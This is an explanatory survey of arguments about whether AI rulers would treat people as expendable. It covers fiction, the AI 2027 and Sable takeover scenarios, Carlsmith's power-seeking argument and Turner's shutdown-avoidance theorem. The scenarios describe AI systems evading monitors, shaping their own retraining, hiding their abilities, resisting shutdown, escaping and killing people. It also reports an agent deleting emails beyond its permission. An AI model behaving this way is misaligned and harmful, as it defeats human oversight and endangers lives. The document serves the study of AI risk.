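# Would people be expendable under AI rule? The arguments and the evidence

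## What AI rule is, and four ways people could be expendable under it

AI rule means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the decisions that determine how people live, and people cannot overrule or remove those systems. No society lives under it today. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised the possibility that people could lose control of machines. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues find that some experts consider such a loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

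People often claim that the rulers of a world under AI rule would treat human beings as expendable, meaning that a person's death or ruin would count for little or nothing in their decisions. Some imagine machines eliminating humanity as an obstacle, while others imagine a state that no longer needs its citizens and lets them go hungry. These two scenarios need different arguments, and only some of the arguments depend on an AI system having the wrong goals.

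Much of what people call government by algorithm falls outside the definition. Software that a benefits office uses to pick out claims for investigation may do serious harm, but a minister can withdraw it, a court can strike down its results, and voters can dismiss the minister. Rule by people through obedient AI also falls outside the definition. Suppose a general uses AI-run drones and surveillance to take over a country. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts a seizure of power like this as a way of disempowering everyone outside the group in charge. Life there might be no freer than under AI rule, but a human gives the orders, and the machines would stop if he told them to.

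AI rule has no sharp boundary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's account, control exists at different levels, and one group can have it while another has lost it. A town might lose all say over its power grid but keep its say over its schools. A company's directors might fully control a system that the company's customers cannot influence. AI rule in the full sense is the extreme case, in which nobody can overrule the AI systems on the questions that matter most.

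### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. A system has a goal if its behaviour reliably tends towards some result, whether or not the system is conscious.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. When a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its answers, the raters cannot check everything, so they reward answers that look right. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but no more likely to be correct. The developers wanted true answers, but the human approval they rewarded was an imperfect stand-in for truth. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is sound. In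 another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual spot.

Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that matter. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, experienced a small-scale version in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and had told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox and then deleted more than 200 messages from her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026),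 describes only an attempt to delete emails. It includes Yue's explanation that the instruction to ask first was lost when the agent condensed its record of the conversation. If that explanation is right, the agent had no purpose opposed to hers.

Whether an episode like this counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and the definitions conflict. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no consensus and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain, which fits Yue's inbox. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, say that the first real cases of this degree occurred in 2026, all involving agents that AI companies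 were running internally. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Permanent rule over living people doesn't clearly fit any of these degrees, because Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control fits AI rule better. Under it, one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People could survive such a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and notes that even an irreversible loss of control will not always bring extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lock in a worse future.

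Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, though researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a very capable one. Uuk and colleagues also hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable by its developers. Stix and colleagues are less confident. They expect that occasional malfunctions would still happen even if somebody solved alignment, and that a malfunction in the wrong place could be enough to cause loss of control. People can also gradually give control away to systems that do exactly what their users ask.

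### Three routes to AI rule

The most familiar route is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Bales describes how this might happen. AI systems become more capable than people in many fields and more numerous, and people build them into armies and economies because they are useful there. They could then coordinate to take power that nobody had given them. Bales assumes this scenario for the sake of argument and doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably.

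Handover is different because people choose it. A partial handover is under way inside the companies that build AI, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as giving AI agents the work of doing research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. At Anthropic, one of the leading companies, AI now writes more than 90% of the code added to the codebase. The share of its AI research that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. These figures come from the company's own voluntary reports.

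People at these companies still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect that to change because, once machines do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit the speed of the whole process, and the gain from automating each of them grows. A company that doesn't automate them falls behind its competitors. This all concerns AI research, and AI rule would require a similar transfer from people to AI in taxation, policing, courts and war.

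Drift can happen without anyone deciding to hand over control. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate more and more decisions, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a city council might adopt an AI system's budget every year because it is better than the one its staff used to write. The staff would retire and nobody would replace them. After fifteen years the council would still have the legal right to reject the budget, but it would have no way to judge the figures and no alternative budget.

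According to Chin and colleagues, an entity in control must be able to set and reset its goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinate parts whose goals fit its own. The councillors can still set goals, but they have lost the means to sense and to decide. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens across the economy, the state and culture.

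One route can also lead to another, since a handover that people chose freely could prepare the way for a takeover. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent, which could then influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch them. Each generation would pass its misalignment on to a more capable one.

### Five outcomes for people

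Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Some writers use the word more broadly than others. Dung (2025), in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example. Bales sets extinction aside and classifies the other cases by the kind of power people lose.

Bales bases his categories on a distinction between power over others and power to do things. One party has power over another when it can get them to do something they would not otherwise do. This is not always wrong. A basketball coach, for example, directs a team's training with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate. Power to do things is a person's capacity to act, above all to find food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life. Bales calls the loss of this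 capacity incapacitation. In his remaining category, disenfranchisement, AI systems rather than humanity as a whole determine how civilisation develops.

With the deaths that Bales leaves out put back in, five outcomes need separating.

Extinction would leave no people alive. Bales notes that it would almost certainly disenfranchise humanity too, except in the unusual case where AI systems carried out a plan that people had made before they died out.

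Mass death means that many people die but some survive. It could result from the most severe form of incapacitation, for instance if AI systems took so much land, energy or water that most people could no longer feed themselves. The survivors could end up in any of the conditions below.

In subjugation, AI systems actively use their domination over people, either to direct their labour or to suppress them so that they cannot interfere. People stay alive partly because they are useful, or because controlling them is easier than killing them.

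People who survive without influence are disenfranchised, but their daily lives stay more or less intact. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. It is also a marginal case of AI rule, because people on Earth would still decide how they live. He mentions a clearer case of AI rule too, a mixed society of people and AI systems in which the systems hold most of the control.

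The last outcome is a comfortable life under a ruler nobody can remove. People have homes, medicine, friends and interesting things to do, and the ruler leaves them alone, though it could interfere whenever it chose. Political philosophers in the republican tradition would call this domination even if the ruler never interfered, but Bales analyzes only power that AI systems actually exercise.

### Four senses of "expendable"

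The outcomes describe what happens to people. The word "expendable" concerns how people figure in the ruler's decisions, and it can mean four things.

People may be in the way of the ruler's goal because they obstruct it, threaten it or occupy something the ruler could use. An AI system trying to build as much computing power as possible might cover farmland with data centres and power stations, and remove the farmers who resisted.

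People may no longer be needed. A state that gets its revenue from machine-run firms and its security from machine soldiers gains nothing from healthy, educated or contented citizens. It might close hospitals without ill will towards the patients, because closing them would not harm anything it depends on.

People may lose out in a trade-off against a goal. If an AI system runs a health service and is told to save as many years of life as its budget allows, it might stop treating the oldest patients and spend the money on children. The older patients' lives count in its calculation, but for less than the other things the money could buy.

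People may also live at a ruler's discretion. An AI ruler might have given everyone a generous income for a century, yet no court, army or electorate could make it continue. Calling these people expendable stretches the word, since the ruler may value them all highly. They are expendable in the sense that nothing outside the ruler's own will would protect them if it stopped valuing them.

In all four cases, people have lost control, because that is part of what AI rule means. The cases differ in whether the ruler must also be misaligned.

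| Sense of "expendable" | Needs a misaligned goal? | What it takes, once people have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| In the way | Yes | A goal that conflicts with people's survival or freedom |
| No longer needed | No | Institutions that can run without people and have no other reason to provide for them |
| Traded off against a goal | No | A target that gives some people's lives little weight |
| At a ruler's discretion | No | Nothing further |

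The "yes" excludes cases where a system's makers want other people gone and build it for that purpose. A "no" means that the argument doesn't require misalignment, though misalignment might well make things worse.

People who are no longer needed could be neglected even if no single system has the wrong goal. A ruler that cared about people would provide for them whether it needed them or not. But one system could run a firm at a profit and another balance a budget, each as its operators asked, with nobody responsible for looking after people who contribute to neither.

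The trade-off is harder to classify. If the health service's designers knew that their target would deprive the oldest patients of treatment and accepted this, the system is doing what they intended. If they meant to protect those patients but failed to include that protection in the target, the system is misaligned in the same way as the chatbot that learned to persuade. The patients lose their treatment in both cases, and under AI rule neither they nor the designers could get the decision reversed.

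## AI rulers in fiction and in published scenarios

Fiction about machine rulers is older than the electronic computer. Most people come across the idea that such rulers would treat humans as expendable in a film or novel before they hear any argument for it. The best-known stories differ in what the ruler wants and why people suffer. Some recent scenarios are also written as stories, but they are meant as forecasts or as part of an argument.

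### The stories and the four senses of "expendable"

People are an obstacle to the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". A factory sells artificial workers to every country, and governments arm them as soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children. A scientist at the factory makes some of the robots more like people, and these robots come to resent their masters and want to rule in their place. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. The plot depends on the assumption that a machine with human feelings would also have human grievances. Samuel Butler had guessed in the nineteenth century that machines would be kind to people they depended on. Čapek's robots depend on people to make more robots, but they kill everyone who could do it.

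In *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, a military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum contributor skluug quotes the films' explanation that Skynet saw all people as a threat and fought back when its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. The plot depends on people having already given one system control of their weapons.

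None of the famous stories is mainly about people who are no longer needed, perhaps because slow neglect makes poor drama. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines need the human population, although each person is replaceable. They have lost the sunlight they ran on, so they grow people in pods for energy and keep them docile in a simulation of the late twentieth century. This makes no physical sense, because a human body gives off no more energy than its food contains, and the machines would do better to burn the food. In a 2003 sequel, one of the machines says they would accept a lower level of survival if humanity died out.

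More often, AI rulers sacrifice people's other interests to a goal. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away kitchen knives, cars and dangerous hobbies, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. People survive but lose nearly everything that made them want to live. The story assumes that the robots' maker could make them pursue a stated goal of safety exactly, without also telling them how much to value freedom.

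In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy. A robot psychologist works out that small errors in their results are deliberate. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, but the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole, so they use the errors to quietly push political opponents out of their jobs. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the same reasoning leads to a coup. A central computer named VIKI concludes that people will destroy themselves through war and pollution, and it sends robots to confine them to their homes and kill those who resist. Both plots assume that a rule protecting individuals would turn into a rule protecting the species.

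In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives up control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer that is supposed to prevent war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments cut the link between the computers, and takes command of the world. It does prevent war between nations, but people now live at its discretion. Its makers had built a system that nobody could switch off and had set no limit on the means it could use.

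Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) concerns a military computer, AM, which has killed all but five people and has tortured those five for more than a century. AM hates its creators for giving it a mind and no freedom to use it. The five live at its discretion, but they are hardly expendable, because AM goes to great trouble to keep them alive.

The ruler in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) wants nothing. People live alone in underground cells, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. The system has infants killed if they look likely to grow up strong, because strength does not suit life in a cell. Over the generations people forget how the Machine works. Its repair system fails, then the Machine itself, and the people underground die. Their lives depended entirely on something outside their control, as they would under a ruler's discretion,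 but no ruler decided anything. The story assumes only that a society could lose the skills that keep it alive and notice too late.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he began publishing in 1987, describe AI rulers that don't treat people as expendable. Artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats of a rich interstellar society. The Minds don't need the human inhabitants and could easily remove them, but they look after them and seem to enjoy their company. People may do more or less what they like, including leave. When a ship in *Excession* (1996) reads people's thoughts without permission, the other Minds shun it. That gives people some protection against one bad Mind, but they would have none if the Minds as a group changed their attitude, which Banks assumes won't happen.

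### Dramatic motives and analysts' motives

Several of these rulers have motives familiar from human villains. AM hates, and Čapek's robots resent their masters and want to be masters themselves. Colossus expects its creator to love it one day. In *The Matrix*, a program that polices the simulation compares humanity to a disease while speaking to a captive.

*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (Keiper and Schulman, 2011) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of research on AI risk, calling it "outright silly" to expect an AI to justify exterminating people with speeches about their obsolescence. He argues that the urge to overthrow a chief comes from the tribal politics in which humans evolved, and that machines do not share this evolutionary history.

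Analysts do take indifference seriously as a motive. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares compare people's position with that of orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land. Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, is closer to indifferent than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who illustrate every article on AI risk with a picture of the Terminator, and others dismiss the films as being about robots that loathe humanity. skluug replies that the plot contains no such hatred. Skynet kills to protect itself, which fits instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including survival.

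In "With Folded Hands", the trouble comes from a badly stated goal. Keiper and Schulman use the example of a robot babysitter to show why a short rule is hard to get right. The robot must do as it is asked and cause no harm, and a child asks for ice cream. To respond, it has to judge nutrition, the child's mood, what the parents would allow, and how much force it may use if the child takes some anyway. Keiper and Schulman also point out that Asimov built his plots on the loopholes and contradictions in his own laws of robotics, although some engineers later quoted those laws with approval.

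"The Evitable Conflict" and *I, Robot* are about protection carried too far. Keiper and Schulman report that one standard criticism of Asimov's laws is that they might work too well, and that robots might extend their task from guarding individuals to guarding humanity. The rulers in these stories wish people no harm, and in that respect it is easier to imagine real designers building them than building AM.

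### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its two endings branch from the same events. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending and die in the "race" ending. The authors wrote the "race" ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation.

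In AI 2027, an invented American company called OpenBrain trains a system, Agent-4, to do AI research. The training rewards success at tasks, but OpenBrain can check the system's honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 develops a drive to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It has almost no concern for what people want, which AI 2027 compares to most people's concern for what insects want. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

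Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials over by giving better advice than anyone else. It persuades American commanders that they need new weapons against China, while a Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, though the governments believe that it will serve everyone.

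For a while people live very well. They have large incomes and cures for most diseases, and many pretend to do jobs that machines now do. Consensus-1 no longer needs them and could kill them at any time, but it lets them live until mid-2030, when they get in the way of further building. By then the robot economy has filled its industrial zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

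Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the killing would be so easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives only one side the benefit of advanced AI, and that an attack with biological weapons looks much less certain to succeed once the defenders have it too. He proposes, among other things, that individuals run AI systems loyal to them on their own machines. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could by then tell an aligned system from a misaligned one. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the defenders would have any AI they could trust.

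The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

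The AI Futures Project now tracks a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI 2027* had put a similar milestone in March 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes their shift towards earlier dates but disagrees with the project about 2027. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in that year at a little under 50%.

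These revisions concern the speed of progress, including when programming would be automated. They aren't evidence about whether Consensus-1 would kill people.

### The Sable story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains a takeover story in its middle part. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic sets a new model, Sable, to work overnight on unsolved maths problems. Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, and its monitors watch for signs that it might. But Sable starts reasoning in a form that the monitors do not recognise, and the training stops restraining it.

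Sable knows Galvanic will retrain it the next day on its overnight work. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's account of what Sable does next. While solving the mathematics problems, Sable keeps repeating the thoughts it wants later copies to have, so that the retraining will strengthen those thoughts along with its mathematics. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture, because the proof would attract attention. After Galvanic releases the model to customers, the copies steal Sable's files, set up a hidden instance on other computers and begin to gather money and human helpers.

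Sable starts killing people because other laboratories might build a rival AI and it cannot reach them all. It still relies on people to keep power stations and factories running, so it can't kill everyone. Instead, it designs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The infection feels like a mild cold and causes twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Each patient needs an individual cure that takes an AI system an hour to work out, so the world uses all its advanced chips to run a version of Sable. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months. The cancers return, and robots replace the workers who die.

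Three years after its escape, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and becomes a superintelligence. Until then, some people have been protected by their usefulness, but now they no longer are. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the survivors deliberately, but they say people might instead die as a side effect, for example if heat from its fusion reactors boiled the oceans or its solar collectors covered the farmland and blocked the sunlight.

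### What a story can establish

A well-made scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, which helps answer anyone who says that takeover makes no sense. The Sable story answers the common objection that software has no hands with a chain of ordinary causes: stolen money, hired helpers, and a researcher with access to a virology laboratory. Writing out the chain can also expose gaps. *AI 2027* says that having to be concrete made its writers notice questions they had not considered before.

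A detailed scenario can't establish that its sequence of events is likely. Two events together are never more probable than either one alone, so each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Readers tend to feel that detail makes a story more likely, because a vivid chain of events is easier to picture than a bare claim. Lifland accepts on AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working through a specific case in detail is still worth doing, even if that case is improbable.

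Showing that one story's details are unlikely does not show that extinction is unlikely. If twenty different stories each had a 1% chance, no two of them could both happen, and all ended in extinction, then extinction would be at least 20% likely. The details are also easy to change. In the book, Sable reasons in strings of numbers, thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips and has a long-term memory. For its video version, AI in Context replaced these features with ones closer to current models and kept the plot.

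Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of their story speculative and offer only its ending as a prediction. They compare it to a game between a person and the chess program Stockfish, in which anyone can foresee that the person will lose but nobody can foresee the program's moves. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people are sure about Stockfish only after seeing chess programs beat strong players in a great many games. There is no such record of superintelligences in conflict with humanity, so confidence in the ending has to come from the premises about what AI systems would want and what they could do. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the book, calls its argument urgent but "not well developed".

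Yudkowsky has long warned against generalising from fictional evidence. People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI usually treat it more like a case from history than a prophecy. But nobody observed the events in the film. A scriptwriter chose them from a vast number of possible futures, for reasons such as needing a fight that the heroes could win. A novelist has to settle on one version of events, whereas a forecaster has to consider several and how probable each one is. Starting from a film also narrows the discussion to one hostile army and leaves out the many other ways to build an AI.

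A claim is not false just because a film contains it. skluug complains that some advocates deny any likeness to *The Terminator* mainly to avoid sounding foolish, even though the underlying worry is the same: people may build machines more powerful than themselves that do not share their goals.

### Stories as training data

Fiction might also influence what AI systems do. Yudkowsky's point that machines lack human ancestry is less reassuring when systems learn from human writing. A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict huge amounts of text, including film plots and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. *AI 2027* says that science-fiction tropes seem to appear in real AI behaviour.

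Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of this. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same kind of text with most material about AI filtered out, including passages about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents ranged from research papers to science-fiction passages and film summaries.

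The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on a passage of *AI 2027*, a model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether an effect carried over to new topics.

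| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra text about hostile AI made the model somewhat worse in the situations that text covered and no worse in others. Removing AI material had a larger effect, but the filter took out research and news as well as fiction, so the result doesn't show how much harm the fiction does. Tice and colleagues also suspect that the model trained on the filtered data hadn't learned the considerations that make bad behaviour tempting.

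Companies train their models further before release, so the researchers did the same, using instruction-following and safety examples. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But some versions given the hostile documents only late in their initial training showed a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The benefit of the favourable documents lasted more consistently. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

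The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. A choice between two written options also shows only which one a model tends to pick, not how it would act. Models this small could not have carried out a long deception or seized control of anything.

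## Would an AI system with the wrong goals seek power over people?

In *AI 2027* and the Sable story, an AI system that acquires goals of its own soon tries to take power. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a leading argument, in six premises, that real systems would do the same. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The short names in the table come from Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

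| Premise | Claim |
|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans. |
| Incentives | People will have strong reasons to build and use such systems. |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use. |
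| Power-seeking | Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage between them. |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. |

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. The total can be low even when each premise is more likely than not. If each premise had a 60% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be just under 5%.

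The fear of a ruthless AI ruler depends mainly on the premises of alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment. The possibility and incentives premises also apply if people hand over power willingly, because they would still need capable systems and a reason to use them. None of the six premises is about killing. The catastrophe premise is a value judgement, which someone could make about a world where everybody lived in comfort but had no say.

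Carlsmith separates misaligned behaviour from mistakes. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, but its goal may be what its designers wanted. Misaligned behaviour also need not involve seeking power. In one of his examples, a system running an electrical grid supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to acquire more computers or stop engineers from replacing it. A system that did those things would be far more dangerous because it would work against every attempt to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive.

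*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well while its developers tested it and differently afterwards.

### Why different goals would call for the same means

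The case for the power-seeking premise rests on instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro proposed a version of the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2012. Bostrom argues that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping the agent's present goals from being changed.

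Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, imagined a machine that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet, along with everyone on it, into computing equipment. The task has nothing to do with power over people, but such power could help the machine complete it. People could end the search for a proof by shutting the machine down or retraining it for other work, so the machine would have a reason to stop them. More processors would speed up the search, and the machine would need material to build them. Most of the same steps would help a machine whose task was to make paperclips.

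A common objection is that AI systems don't share the evolutionary history behind people's craving for power. Carlsmith replies that the argument is based on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. He takes more seriously a different version of the objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to create systems that don't seek power, and that this might not be very hard.

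He also describes an experiment in which AI agents learned to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to grab the movable objects, and the hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could use them. The setting was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour.

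Instrumental convergence could still fail to hold for a particular system. The grid system might plan cleverly to favour one town without ever considering plans that involve taking control. It would then have to keep passing over an option it was quite capable of finding. Carlsmith suspects this would be delicate to arrange, but he regards it as an open question.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this reasoning into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared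 with the same reward now.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent may pick any of them and stay there. A computer gives each of the four rooms a random reward between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will go right three times in four, even though nobody gave it a preference for having more options.

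Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount factor. V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the room on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The hall on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

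The theorem doesn't need random rewards. If the four rewards are fixed at 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to distribute them among the rooms, and the 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the environment, if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

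Shutdown is the most important case for loss of control. Researchers often model it as a single state that the agent can't leave, whereas an agent that keeps running can still reach many other states. Turner and colleagues show that agents maximising their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, it is best not to die straight away under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring. This tendency depends on how much the agent values future reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next state, so it gains nothing by keeping later options open.

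The result applies to optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see everything relevant. Real AI systems seldom have optimal policies and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers anyone else. Developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a count that gives every rearrangement equal weight may be a poor guide to the systems they build.

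### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's inference has a gap. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve many of its goals, because pursuing power could conflict with its other goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

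Carlsmith's conclusion requires an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unattractive.

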